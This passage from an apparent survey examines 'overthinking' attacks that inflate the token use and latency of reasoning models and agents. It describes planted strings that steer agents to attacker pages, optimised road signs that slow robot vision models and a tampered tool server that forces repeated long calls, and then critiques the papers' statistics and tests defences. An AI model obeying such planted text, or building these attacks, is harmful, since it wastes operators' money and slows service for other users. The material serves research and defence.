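Agents often cut or summarise cluttered pages such as shop listings, so long planted text doesn't always reach the model intact. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) get around this by planting a short string that leads the agent to open a page the attacker controls, which contains the long text.

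In the first stage, the attacker searches for a string that makes the agent open the page. An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients, as in the suffix searches described earlier. Otherwise, the attacker relies on the next-token probabilities that some APIs return, or on a substitute model. The string can go in a web page or email that the agent reads, or in the application's own instructions, though an attacker who can edit those already has considerable access.

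The attacker's page contains a hard problem and a set of standing instructions to keep reasoning at length. The tested agents alternate between a written "Thought" and an "Action", and they reread the whole history before each step. The standing instructions therefore go on affecting the agent after it has left the page. The researchers improve the page with a search like the one Kumar and colleagues used for decoys, but they run the whole agent to test each variant. The score adds three terms with equal weight:

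- the average lengthening of the agent's text per turn
- whether the task still ends correctly
- a penalty for results that vary between runs

As with POT's score, an attack that spoils the task can still score well if it adds enough length, but in practice the tasks still ended correctly. The table shows results for a shopping agent that has already opened the attacker's page.

| Model | Time per task | Visible tokens per turn | Task accuracy |
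|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 s → 170 s | 5.1 times as many | 92% → 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 s → 325 s | 9.7 times as many | 95% → 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s → 310 s | 9.1 times as many | 96% → 96.3% |

Agents for email and operating-system tasks slowed down by factors of between 9 and 11. GPT-3.5-Turbo's time rose far more than its tokens per turn, perhaps because it also took more turns.

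These results count only runs in which the first stage succeeded. When the attacker had access to the model's weights, the planted string made the agent open the page in 89% to 95% of attempts. Without that access, on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, it did so in 39% to 58%. Li, Mu and colleagues estimate the success rate of the whole attack by multiplying the first-stage rate by the share of runs in which the agent then starts on the planted problem. For the shopping agent, with the string in a web page, the estimate is about 87% on Llama and 48% on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

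An attacker would need many trial runs. Tuning a page for GPT-3.5-Turbo took 900 runs of the agent and nearly 20 million tokens, plus about $10 for the string. Some of the reported figures conflict. The stated limit for the first search is 500 steps, but several of its reported averages are higher. For Llama in the shopping task, the string's success rate is 95% after 50 steps in one table and 74% after 120 steps in another.

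The token counts cover only the visible Thoughts and Actions. Two of the three models in the table, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B, aren't reasoning models. *OTora* is therefore better evidence that a planted page can slow an agent down than that it can lengthen a hidden chain of thought.

### Text in a robot's field of view

Five extra minutes on a shopping task is a nuisance, but a robot may need an answer within seconds. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested whether a readable sign could delay a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model receives a picture from the robot's camera and a fixed instruction to state a driving decision in one sentence. The attacker can put a sign in the camera's view but has no access to the software.

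The search for effective signs had three steps. First, a small language model wrote candidate texts of five kinds: calculations, planning problems, ethical dilemmas, requests to reason carefully, and elaborate formatting rules. The researchers pasted these onto 1,500 road photographs and measured how much longer Gemma3-27B's responses became.

Next, they compared the opening words of the responses to the 150 texts with the largest effect (group H) and the 150 with the smallest (group L). Each word w received the score

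Score(w) = log [ (count of w in H + 1) / (count of w in L + 1) ]

Words such as "ethical" and "pseudocode" scored high, which means they tended to open the long responses.

Finally, a genetic algorithm divided the strongest texts into parts, such as a scenario, a conflict and a request for a decision, and recombined them. To rank a new text, the researchers generated only the first 32 tokens of the model's response and added up the word scores. They ran full responses for the five highest-ranked texts in each generation, and for the five lowest-ranked as a check.

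The shortcut saves a lot of time because a full response to a strong text could take more than 80 seconds. Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the quick score and the full response time, over 3,000 responses that came only from the top and bottom five candidates of each generation. Leaving out the middle usually raises a correlation, so the score is probably less accurate for ordinary candidates.

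They then tested the best four texts on 3,000 new road scenes, running each combination three times. The table gives the range of average slowdowns across the four texts, the added delay that 5% of attacked samples exceeded, and the slowdown from a printed sign.

| Model | Slowdown, road scenes | Delay exceeded by 1 in 20 | Slowdown, printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 | 29.5 s | 4.74 |
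| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 | 69.5 s | 2.06 |
| Gemma3 | 2.25 to 6.96 | 36.7 s | 2.03 |

The 6.96 ratio is a best case, because it is the highest of the four averages and Han and colleagues tuned the texts on Gemma3 itself. The text that produced it had a comparatively weak effect on Kimi-VL. The results for Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL are a fairer test of what an attacker could do to an unfamiliar model. The ratio also doesn't show the delay in seconds, which was longest for Qwen3-VL.

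In a smaller test on 100 images, one of the same four texts caused a slowdown of 16.75 on Gemma3, although none of them exceeded 6.96 on the full set. The slowdown varied widely between images, so a small sample can give a very inaccurate estimate.

That smaller test also included controls. An unrelated paragraph had almost no effect, with ratios between 0.97 and 1.04. A plain request to reason step by step slowed Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL by about a third and Gemma3 by a factor of 3.5. So text in the picture doesn't slow the model just by being there, but Gemma3 responds strongly even to an obvious request. Decoys from OverThink, pasted onto the images in the same way, slowed Gemma3 by factors of 2.4 to 3.8 and hardly affected the other two. OverThink designed its decoys for text that a model reads directly, so this comparison puts them at a disadvantage.

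In the physical test, the researchers mounted a camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office and placed an A3 sign about two metres away. All three models slowed down, so the effect can persist with a real camera. The order of the models reversed, with Gemma3 slowing down least and Kimi-VL most. The test covered one static scene, with three runs per condition.

Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response took longer, whether or not the driving decision changed, so their results can't show that the robot would still have made the right choice. In one of their examples, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer when the sign contained unrelated text and 47.7 seconds when it contained optimised text. Even eight seconds is too long for a braking decision, so a model this slow is suited only to decisions that can wait.

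### Tools that drag out a task

A model can also waste tokens while calling a tool. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, assume that the attacker controls a tool server, a program that offers agents a function such as unit conversion. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The attacker has only black-box access to the model, and the attack has no effect until the agent chooses to call that tool.

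The altered server keeps the tool's name and real function, and changes only the text the agent reads. That text instructs the agent to send a step number and a long list of numbers with every call. If the list is complete, the server replies that the job is in progress and requests the next step. If the agent shortens the list, the server requests it again. After the final step, the server returns the result the original tool would have returned immediately. A provider's output limit applies to each response, so an agent that makes six calls under a limit of 16,384 tokens can write about 98,000 tokens in total.

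Zhou and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to find effective wording. This method explores a branching set of choices and runs more trials on the promising branches. Here, each branch is a small edit to the server's text. They searched first for edits that make the agent keep calling the tool, then for edits that make it write the full list each time.

The tests used six open-weight models on a simulated agent. The table covers the 261 queries from the ToolBench set. "Success under attack" counts a query only if the agent completed the task and followed the long procedure.

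| Model | Output tokens per query | Success, no attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 (315) | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 638 → 65,273 (102) | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 (100) | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 (483) | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 (333) | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 (66) | 90.4% | 84.3% |

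Mistral Large had the largest factor, 658, on a second set of queries where its normal output was only 87 tokens. These factors are far higher than those for hidden reasoning, but the extra tokens are mostly lists of numbers that the agent sends to the tool, so a user who opened the log of tool calls would notice them immediately.

Even without any search, a handwritten version of the server text made Llama produce 71,032 tokens. On Qwen, the search raised the total from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens and the success rate from 51% to 81%, so it mattered more for models that were less likely to follow the procedure.

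The tools in the simulation returned fixed placeholder results, and each query needed only one tool. A real agent has other tools to choose from, and its developer may have vetted the server.

### Slower service for other users

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the attack slowed other requests on the same server. They served each model with vLLM on a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips, processed 25 queries at a time, and ran a fixed set of ordinary requests alongside them. On ToolBench, the attack reduced the speed of the ordinary requests by 38% to 65%. The largest drop was on Seed-32B, from 4,001 tokens per second to 1,417. On the second set, the reduction was 35% to 66%.

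The same test included an OverThink decoy, placed in the user's question because these tasks don't retrieve documents. The decoy had a negligible effect on ordinary requests for most of the models, but Mistral Large's speed fell by 20% on the second set and GLM's by about 15% on both. Zhou and colleagues call the effect negligible without making these exceptions. Other models ran slightly faster with the attack than without it, so changes of a few per cent are probably noise.

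These results fit the earlier finding that continuous batching protects other users from attacks that only lengthen the output, provided the extra length is modest. The protection weakens when many queries each generate more than 60,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to pressure on the chips' memory, where peak use rose from under 1% to between 35% and 74%. Memory never filled up, though, so much of the loss may come from the extra text taking up the chips' computing time.

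The attack load was also unusually heavy, because the altered tool server handled every query in the attacked group. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time and found a similar loss, about half, with only 10% of requests malicious. Neither result shows what would happen to a large service if one request in a thousand were an attack. Zhou and colleagues measured speed in tokens per second, not how long the slowest users waited, so their test can't be compared directly with the queue example.

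### Attacks outside research

None of the four studies in this section documents an overthinking attack by anyone other than researchers. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 Associated Press report in which DeepSeek said it had suffered "large-scale malicious attacks". They don't identify these as overthinking attacks, and a flood of ordinary traffic would fit the description equally well.

A sudden jump in a company's bill isn't evidence of an overthinking attack either. Someone may be using a stolen API key, in which case the logs will contain requests that the company's application never sent. An agent may also have kept running without any attacker, for example by repeating a failed step until it reached a limit. In an overthinking attack by a third party, the requests come from genuine users and the answers look normal, but particular documents or tools lead to unusually long outputs.

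An operator would have to find the altered text and run the same request several times with and without it to confirm this kind of attack. Few operators are likely to do this just because a response was slow and expensive. If the provider hides the chain of thought, the operator could also mistake the attack for a hard question. A lack of public reports would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

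## Whether answers stay the same and whether the multiples can be compared

Papers on overthinking attacks usually claim that the chain of thought became several times longer. When the attacker wants to go unnoticed, the papers also claim that the answer stayed the same. Both claims depend on measurement methods that differ between papers.

### Four ways to check the answer

Kumar and colleagues measure accuracy with a language model that compares the claims in each response with reference facts, and they correct its mistakes by hand. They score contextual correctness as 1 if the response covers only the user's question, 0.5 if it also makes claims about the decoy, and 0 if it is entirely about the decoy. For coding agents, they use unit tests. Li, Huang and colleagues compare answers under attack with the unattacked ones only during their search, and report accuracy.

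Of these tests, only a comparison with the unattacked answer directly measures whether the answer stayed the same. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and a model says 1930 without the attack and 1928 with it. The answer has changed, but accuracy is zero both times. Unit tests can also miss a change, since two quite different programs can pass all of them.

The limits on changed answers worked out earlier for POT apply to any pair of accuracy figures. Let a be the share of correct answers without the attack and b the share with it. If each question has one correct answer, the share of answers that changed is at least |a − b| and at most 2 − a − b (or 100%, if that is smaller). In one test, GPT-5 got 43 of 50 questions right without an attack and 43 with one, so between 0 and 14 of its answers could have changed. On the object problems in MuSR, o1's accuracy went from 34% to 30%, which could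 happen even if every answer changed.

Accuracy scores limit how many answers could have changed most tightly when they are perfect. On SQuAD, o1, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and o4-mini answered all 100 questions correctly with and without the decoy, so their answers must have matched. This is the best evidence in the nine-model test that the attack preserves answers, although SQuAD's questions are easy. Grok also got all 100 right without the attack, but only 90 with it. If the attack had no effect and answers were equally likely to switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right, ten switches would all go the same way about once in 500 tries. Across the test's 45 comparisons, the chance of at least one result that lopsided would be about 8%.

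### What 50 questions can establish

Kumar and colleagues compared four versions of their attack on 50 FreshQA questions. The table converts their accuracy percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Model | Inserted text | Reasoning tokens | Correct out of 50 | Contextual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 560 | 43 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | General | 3,600 | 44 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | General, after the search | 11,900 | 40 | 100% |
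| GPT-5 | Page-specific | 13,600 | 43 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Page-specific, after the search | 15,500 | 43 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 550 | 45 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 3,200 | 43 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, after the search | 6,300 | 39 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Page-specific | 6,800 | 41 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Page-specific, after the search | 12,800 | 40 | 80% |

GPT-5's largest fall in accuracy was from 86% to 80%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in such a difference, is

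SE = √[ a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n ]

With a = 0.86, b = 0.80 and n = 50, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points. The 6-point fall is smaller than that, so we can't distinguish it from no change. DeepSeek-R1's 12-point fall, from 90% to 78%, has a standard error of 7.2 points. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 10% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

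The formula assumes that the answers with and without the attack are independent, but both sets are answers to the same 50 questions. A model tends to get the same questions right each time, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller than the formula gives. A better test would count only the answers that switched between right and wrong. If six of DeepSeek-R1's answers got worse and none got better, chance would produce a result at least that one-sided about 3% of the time. If 11 got worse and five got better, it would do so 21% of the time. Both cases fit the published percentages. For GPT-5, even the most one-sided case that fits, with three worse and none better, would occur by chance 25% of the time.

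A difference that could be due to chance is also weak evidence that the attack did no harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 86% to 81%, researchers would need about 860 questions in each condition, assuming independence. If they compared answers question by question and one in ten switched between correct and incorrect, about 310 questions would be enough.

Pooling many small tests makes small effects easier to detect. If the attack had no effect, a split at least as uneven as the 30 falls and nine rises in the nine-model test would occur about once in a thousand tries. A single test on 50 questions would almost certainly miss the average fall of about two points.

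The strongest attacks in the table are also the easiest to notice. DeepSeek-R1's contextual correctness of 80% means that between 10 and 20 of its 50 responses contained material about the decoy, depending on how many scored 0 and how many 0.5. The page-specific attacks beat the general ones in every pairing, but the general template was ahead every time in the earlier test on five questions. DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests, so five questions were too few to rank even the attacks.

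### Fixed and proportional costs

In the nine-model test, the decoy problem added a nearly fixed number of tokens to o1's reasoning. If the decoy always adds D tokens to a question that normally takes B, the factor is

1 + D/B

On average, the decoy added about 6,650 tokens to o1's reasoning. The last column shows the factor predicted from that one number for each kind of question.

| Questions | No attack | Under attack | Reported factor | Predicted factor |
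|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 42.6 |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 12.7 |
| MuSR, objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 10.2 |
| MuSR, teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 6.6 |
| MuSR, murders | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 6.1 |

The prediction uses an average from the same data, so it isn't an independent test, but that one average reproduces five factors ranging from 6 to 46. At $10 per million output tokens, the decoy would cost the developer roughly 6 to 7 cents each time, whether the paper reports a factor of 6 or 46.

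The pattern holds for some other models too. Across the five kinds of question, the totals under attack varied by less than 20% for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Grok. GPT-5's total ranged from 2,940 to 6,180 tokens and tended to be higher on questions that already needed more reasoning without the attack. DeepSeek-R1, which probably skipped the puzzle on most MuSR questions, doesn't fit the pattern at all.

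POT adds more tokens when a question already needs long reasoning, but the increase isn't proportional to the original length. It multiplied o1's token count by 8.3 on MathQA and by 3.1 on AIME.

Factors can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order. OverThink's factor of 46 on o1 is about 15 times POT's factor of 3.1 on AIME, but POT added 13,034 tokens per question on AIME, nearly twice as many as OverThink's decoy added. An attacker who wants to run up a bill would prefer POT if users asked questions as hard as AIME's.

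The reported factor also depends on how researchers average across questions. Suppose an attack raises the token count from 100 to 7,100 on one question and from 1,000 to 8,000 on another. Dividing the average count with the attack by the average without it gives a factor of 13.7. Averaging the two questions' separate factors, 71 and 8, gives 39.5. *CODE* used the second method to get its factors of up to 43.

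The ratio of output length to prompt length that Liu and colleagues use is even harder to compare. In their tests, OverThink has a ratio of 5.85. For o1 on FreshQA, the counts from Kumar and colleagues give a ratio of only 0.95, because the Wikipedia text is longer than the model's output, although the amplification factor for the same experiment is 13.

### When researchers test each other's attacks

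Kumar and colleagues also ran three rival methods on o1 with FreshQA questions. The fourth column recalculates the factors from their token counts.

| Method | Reasoning tokens | Printed factor | Recalculated | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 920 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| ReasoningBomb | 1,100 | 1.12 | 1.2 | 80% | 50% |
| TextGrad | 590 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 60% | 100% |
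| CatAttack | 1,610 | 1.2 | 1.75 | 80% | 50% |
| OverThink | 13,500 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 100% | 100% |

Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 20 points, as it would be in a test of five questions, although Kumar and colleagues say they used 50 for comparisons of this kind. If there were only five, each wrong answer lowered a method's accuracy by 20 points, and the difference between factors of 1.1 and 1.2 is not meaningful.

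ReasoningBomb's factor was only 1.12 in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, despite the long outputs that Liu and colleagues recorded, probably because the prompts differed. Liu and colleagues used the puzzle as the whole prompt. Kumar and colleagues paired it with a factual question, and the model probably didn't need to finish the puzzle to answer it. The contextual correctness of 50% suggests that o1 often mentioned the puzzle in its response without working on it for long.

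CatAttack was also designed for a different purpose, which is to reduce accuracy on maths problems. TextGrad had little signal to guide it towards longer reasoning because, according to Kumar and colleagues, most small changes to an input either leave the token count about the same or spoil the answer.

Liu and colleagues ran the reverse comparison, using OverThink's general template. It produced an average of 7,928 output tokens across the ten models, less than half of ReasoningBomb's 18,759. On DeepSeek-R1 it produced 1,067 tokens, close to the 791 for ordinary trivia questions, while the best ReasoningBomb puzzles produced 21,538. On GPT-5, however, OverThink produced more tokens than the best of the three trained generators, 11,301 against 9,746. It also produced slightly more on MiniMax-M2.

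Liu and colleagues calculate the "± 5,289" next to OverThink's GPT-5 result by running each prompt three times, taking half the gap between the longest and shortest outputs, and averaging over the prompts. If output lengths are normally distributed, this is about 0.85 standard deviations of a single run. The figure indicates how much output length varies between runs of the same prompt. It isn't a margin of error for the average, because that depends on the number of prompts and how much they differ from one another.

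The low DeepSeek-R1 result doesn't necessarily contradict Kumar and colleagues, since their own decoys barely lengthened that model's reasoning on MuSR. A decoy's effect on some models seems to depend heavily on the prompt it is inserted into.

The effect of OverThink decoys on accuracy has differed between tests. When Li, Huang and colleagues added them to maths questions, o1's accuracy on MathQA fell from 95% to between 70% and 80%, depending on the version. In Kumar and colleagues' test on FreshQA, o1's accuracy rose from 91% to 95%. Perhaps a second calculation interferes more with a maths problem than with looking up a fact. Li, Huang and colleagues may also have adapted the decoys less carefully than Kumar and colleagues would have. Neither set of results shows which attack is stronger in general.

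### Figures that disagree within a paper

Some discrepancies are in the papers themselves. One is the mismatch between 17 and 12.7 for coding agents. Another is in Kumar and colleagues' paper, which gives GPT-5's unattacked average on the 50 questions as 640 tokens in the results table but 560 in the text. The printed factors match 560, so the table above uses that figure. If 640 were correct, the largest factor would be 24.2 instead of 27.7.

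Other differences arise because the figures cover different attacks or models. Kumar and colleagues report a factor of 13 on FreshQA in their abstract and 27 in their conclusion because the first comes from the general template in the nine-model test and the second from the strongest attack on GPT-5. Liu and colleagues report more reasoning tokens (19,263) than total output tokens (18,759) because the reasoning average covers only the eight reasoning models, while the output average covers all ten models, including two that wrote much shorter responses.

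A few of the factors printed in POT don't quite match its token counts. For example, 5,978 divided by 712 is 8.4, not 8.3. Errors this small don't affect any conclusion, but the error in CatAttack's factor matters more. The printed 1.2 suggests almost no effect, while the token counts give 1.75.

### What a comparable report would contain

To make results comparable across papers, researchers could report:

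- **Token counts:** the average with and without the attack, the number of tokens added, and the ratio of the two averages, along with the median and the spread across questions.
- **Changed answers:** how many answers went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another, next to the same counts for two runs without the attack.
- **Fresh runs:** results from running the final attack text again after the search ended.
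- **Conditions:** the model version, effort setting and output limit, along with the length of the input and where the attack text went.
- **Rival methods:** a result in the setting each method was designed for, next to the result in the new setting.

Most of this requires little extra computation. Running 100 SQuAD questions twice with the decoy and twice without it would take 400 calls. At o1's average counts, those calls would use about 1.5 million reasoning tokens, which would cost about $15 at $10 per million.

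## Tests of defences

A defender can check the input before the model reads it, intervene while the model reasons, or limit how much each request and user can consume. Kumar and colleagues tried several input checks against their own attack. Research on ending a chain of thought early mostly aims to make ordinary use cheaper, so researchers measure tokens and accuracy without an attacker. Sources mostly recommend spending caps and timeouts without testing them.

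### Guardrails, filters and paraphrasing

A guardrail is a program, often a small language model, that reads incoming text and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues tested the open-source Llama Guard and two industry products, Lakera and GA Guard, on MuSR stories containing OverThink's general decoy template. None flagged any of the stories. According to Kumar and colleagues, such tools look for signs of attempts to break a model's rules, such as strings of odd characters or forbidden content, and the decoy, a Markov decision process, contains neither. The result is least surprising for Llama Guard, because it checks whether a prompt is safe, and a calculation about rewards is safe in that sense.

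Kumar and colleagues expect that a detector looking for puzzles that don't fit the rest of the page would catch the template. They tested a similar defence, in which GPT-4o filtered each story to keep only what was relevant to the question. They also tested paraphrasing, in which a language model rewrites the retrieved text to try to break up the puzzle while keeping the facts.

| Defence | Inserted text | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
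|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Page-specific | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Page-specific | 820 | 40% | 100% |

The paper describes the filter as effective at removing decoys, but against the general template it saved only 18% of the tokens, and every response was entirely about the puzzle. GPT-4o probably kept the puzzle and discarded the story because the template presents the puzzle as essential to the user's question, and the filter was meant to keep whatever the question needed.

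The filter removed the extra reasoning caused by the page-specific attack, but it probably also removed facts that the model needed, as that attack is designed to make it do. This is a fair test against an attacker who knows about the filter. Accuracy fell to 30% in the table. The text gives 40% but also describes a fall of roughly half, which fits the table better. An attacker who fails to waste tokens may therefore still make the answer wrong.

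Paraphrasing worked better on tokens. The text describes the remaining increase under the page-specific attack as substantial, but it amounts to 280 tokens.

The accuracy figures are hard to trust. They are all multiples of 10%, as they would be if the test used only ten questions, and the 100% in the second row is higher than any model's MuSR score in the nine-model test. With ten questions, a gap as large as the one between 60% and 100% would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

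Two missing comparisons matter more. Kumar and colleagues don't report how filtering and paraphrasing affect unaltered stories, so the effect on legitimate users is unknown. The evidence in MuSR is spread across a long narrative, so a filter might well remove part of it even without an attack. They also give no result for the page-specific attack without a defence, so it is unclear how many tokens the defences save against it.

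Both methods also cost money on every request. Paraphrasing a MuSR story with the planted text takes about 1,300 output tokens, roughly the length of the story, and saved 3,460 reasoning tokens on each attacked request. At equal token prices, paraphrasing would pay for itself only if at least about 38% of requests involved an altered page, or about 4% if the paraphrasing model cost a tenth as much. On FreshQA, paraphrasing the roughly 7,600 tokens of retrieved text would take more tokens than the decoy added to o1's reasoning. Developers could reduce this cost by saving each paraphrase and reusing it for later questions about the same page.

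### Hard questions also need many tokens

A long chain of thought could result from an attack or from a hard question. With a decoy in the text, o1 used an average of 7,440 reasoning tokens on SQuAD questions. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, it used an average of 6,272 on AIME 2024 problems without any attack. A cap of 5,000 tokens would cut off a chain of either length. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can also send competition problems, and nothing in the text would distinguish those requests from a student's.

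A provider can cap the reasoning, whatever its cause. Gu and colleagues call this a work budget, and they distinguish caps on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from caps on the results that leave it. A limit on the visible answer, for example, would not limit the hidden chain of thought. They also warn that work budgets can make a system less useful and less fair.

How much a cap harms ordinary users depends on how well it fits the question. If run lengths vary as much as in the earlier invented examples, a cap at three times a question's median length would cut off about 1.4% of ordinary runs, and a cap at twice the median about 8%. The tighter cap would limit the amplification factor to about 2 on a question where OverThink might otherwise reach 46.

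But the normal length varies a lot between questions. A single cap of 3,900 tokens, three times o1's average on the MuSR murder mysteries, would still let an attack make o1's chain on a SQuAD question 24 times as long. The same problem affects an alarm that reports unusually long chains without stopping them. It should work well for an application whose questions are all alike, and badly for a general chatbot.

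A cap on the length of each response also fails if an attacker can increase the number of responses, as the malicious tool server did, so a cap for agents has to cover the whole task.

Effort settings limit reasoning length less strictly than caps do. The table shows o1's token counts at each effort level, both normally and under attack, from the earlier test of these settings.

| Effort | No attack | Under attack |
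|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 |
| High | 810 | 10,180 |

Going from high to low effort roughly halved the tokens in both columns. Under attack, o1 at low effort still used six times as many tokens as it normally uses at high effort. Lowering the effort therefore reduces the extra tokens an attack causes but doesn't prevent the attack. The medium figures match the earlier test on five questions, so the others probably come from five questions too. The results don't include accuracy.

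### How much early stopping could save

A model could also stop once more reasoning is unlikely to improve its answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much reasoning this could save. They had six open-weight models generate 16 chains of thought for each of 963 questions from AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They divided each chain into steps of roughly 256 tokens, cut it after each step, and had the model answer 16 times from each shortened chain.

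For each chain, they found the earliest cut that gave the highest share of correct answers. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after this cut, and answers based on the complete chain were 9.0 percentage points less accurate than answers based on the chain up to the cut. Both figures are probably too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. The accuracy gap would have been 11.1 points with four answers per cut and 9.9 with eight, and it was still shrinking at 16.

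Guan and colleagues then compared three strategies. Routing decides before the model starts whether it should reason at all. A per-question budget gives each question its own cap. Early exit makes the decision separately in every run, while the model is reasoning. For each strategy, they calculated the highest accuracy available at an average cost of at most B tokens:

F(B) = max (1/N) Σ r(a_i), subject to (1/N) Σ c(a_i) ≤ B

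Here a_i is the i-th decision, c(a_i) is the number of tokens it uses, r(a_i) is the resulting accuracy, and N is the number of decisions. Complete chains gave 72.3% accuracy on average.

| Strategy | Share of tokens needed to match complete chains | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | 73% |
| Per-question budget | 35.0% | 76% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | 81% |

These figures are upper limits, because the calculation uses the measured accuracy at every cut, which is unknown when a real request arrives. Guan and colleagues also adapted one published method for each strategy, and all three fell below these limits. They plot the gaps as curves but give no single figure for the tokens each method saved. Their token counts also exclude the computation that the stopping methods need.

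The strictest budget, which allowed no reasoning, reduced average accuracy to 36%, about half the normal level. Accuracy fell from 95% to 69% on MATH-500 and from 67% to 13% on AIME.

The experiments didn't include attacks, so the savings might not carry over to them. OverThink's template instructs the model to solve the puzzle before answering, so a cut at 14% of the chain could come before the model has considered the user's question. Even then, the model might answer a simple factual question correctly.

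An attacker who knows the stopping rule could also try to defeat it. ThinkBrake, the early-exit method in the comparison, checks at the end of each step how likely the model is to end its reasoning there. It stops the model when

log p(v) − log p(EOT) ≤ θ

where EOT is the token that ends the reasoning, v is the most likely other token, and θ is a threshold set in advance. The gradient attack by Si and colleagues includes a term that lowers the probability of exactly this token. A suffix tuned that way should keep ThinkBrake from stopping the model, though this is a prediction from how the two methods work.

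### Detecting runaway reasoning from attention

RADAR, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tries to distinguish useful reasoning from runaway reasoning without relying on length alone. It uses attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. The method sorts responses into four states:

- **Direct answering:** the model works towards an answer without reconsidering anything.
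- **Effective reflection:** the model reconsiders between one and five times and makes progress by doing so.
- **Excessive reflection:** the model reconsiders more than five times and adds little.
- **Persistent looping:** the model repeats near-identical text until it reaches the output limit.

RADAR takes two measurements as the model writes. One is the share of attention that goes to the prompt, although the printed formula adds up the attention on the model's own text instead. The other compares how the model spreads its attention over the same words in the prompt and in its own text:

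CTS = 1 − ½ Σ_v |q_P(v) − q_G(v)|

Here q_P(v) is the share of the prompt's attention that goes to token v, and q_G(v) is the corresponding share within the generated text. A value of 1 means the two patterns are identical. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the value averaged 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, compared with 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping. A simple classifier combines the trend in the first measurement, the level of the second, and the number of tokens so far.

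Across five open-weight models, the classifier chose the right state for 89.8% of responses on average, with a range of 84.3% to 93.8%. The tests combined ordinary maths and knowledge questions with four methods of causing runaway reasoning, including missing premises. The classifier recognised every loop that missing-premise questions caused, even though its training examples of looping came from a different attack, which is good evidence that it detects something general about loops.

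It's less clear what should count as a false alarm. In one prompt, a bag holds chocolate bars and candied apples weighing 2,600 g in total, and the user asks why the answer is 1,937 g. GLM-4.7-Flash worked out the correct weight, then went on guessing how the user might have miscopied the numbers, and stopped normally after 2,583 tokens. RADAR labelled all of this model's responses to such prompts as excessive reflection, although none of them looped. Cutting them short would have saved some tokens, but the prompts contained errors that deserved some thought.

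An early warning is useful only if it doesn't interrupt too many ordinary requests. On missing-premise questions, RADAR's estimated probability of runaway reasoning reached 50% after about 450 tokens and 90% after about 1,600, long before the repetition began. These averages come only from successful attacks, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often ordinary responses reach 50% that early. If 5% of them did and one request in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

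When RADAR detects runaway reasoning, it shifts the model's attention back towards the pattern seen in normal responses instead of stopping the model. On average, this reduced the share of attacked responses that looped, from 37.0% to 27.2%. On missing-premise questions, the share fell only from 60.8% to 52.8%. Zhang and colleagues also compared RADAR with two other methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

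| Method | Attacked responses that looped | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| AUSteer, which adjusts selected activations inside the model | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Ban on repeating any three-token sequence | 0.0% | 58.4% |

AUSteer did slightly better than RADAR on both measures. The ban eliminates loops almost by definition, but a model could still generate text up to its length limit without repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues report no token savings for any of these methods and no test against an attacker who knows about RADAR. Only someone who runs the model can use RADAR, because it needs the attention weights.

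RADAR would probably miss a decoy problem, because a long derivation that keeps making progress counts as direct answering under its definitions, and so would solving a Markov decision process step by step. None of the attacks tested used a decoy.

### A second model that reads the chain

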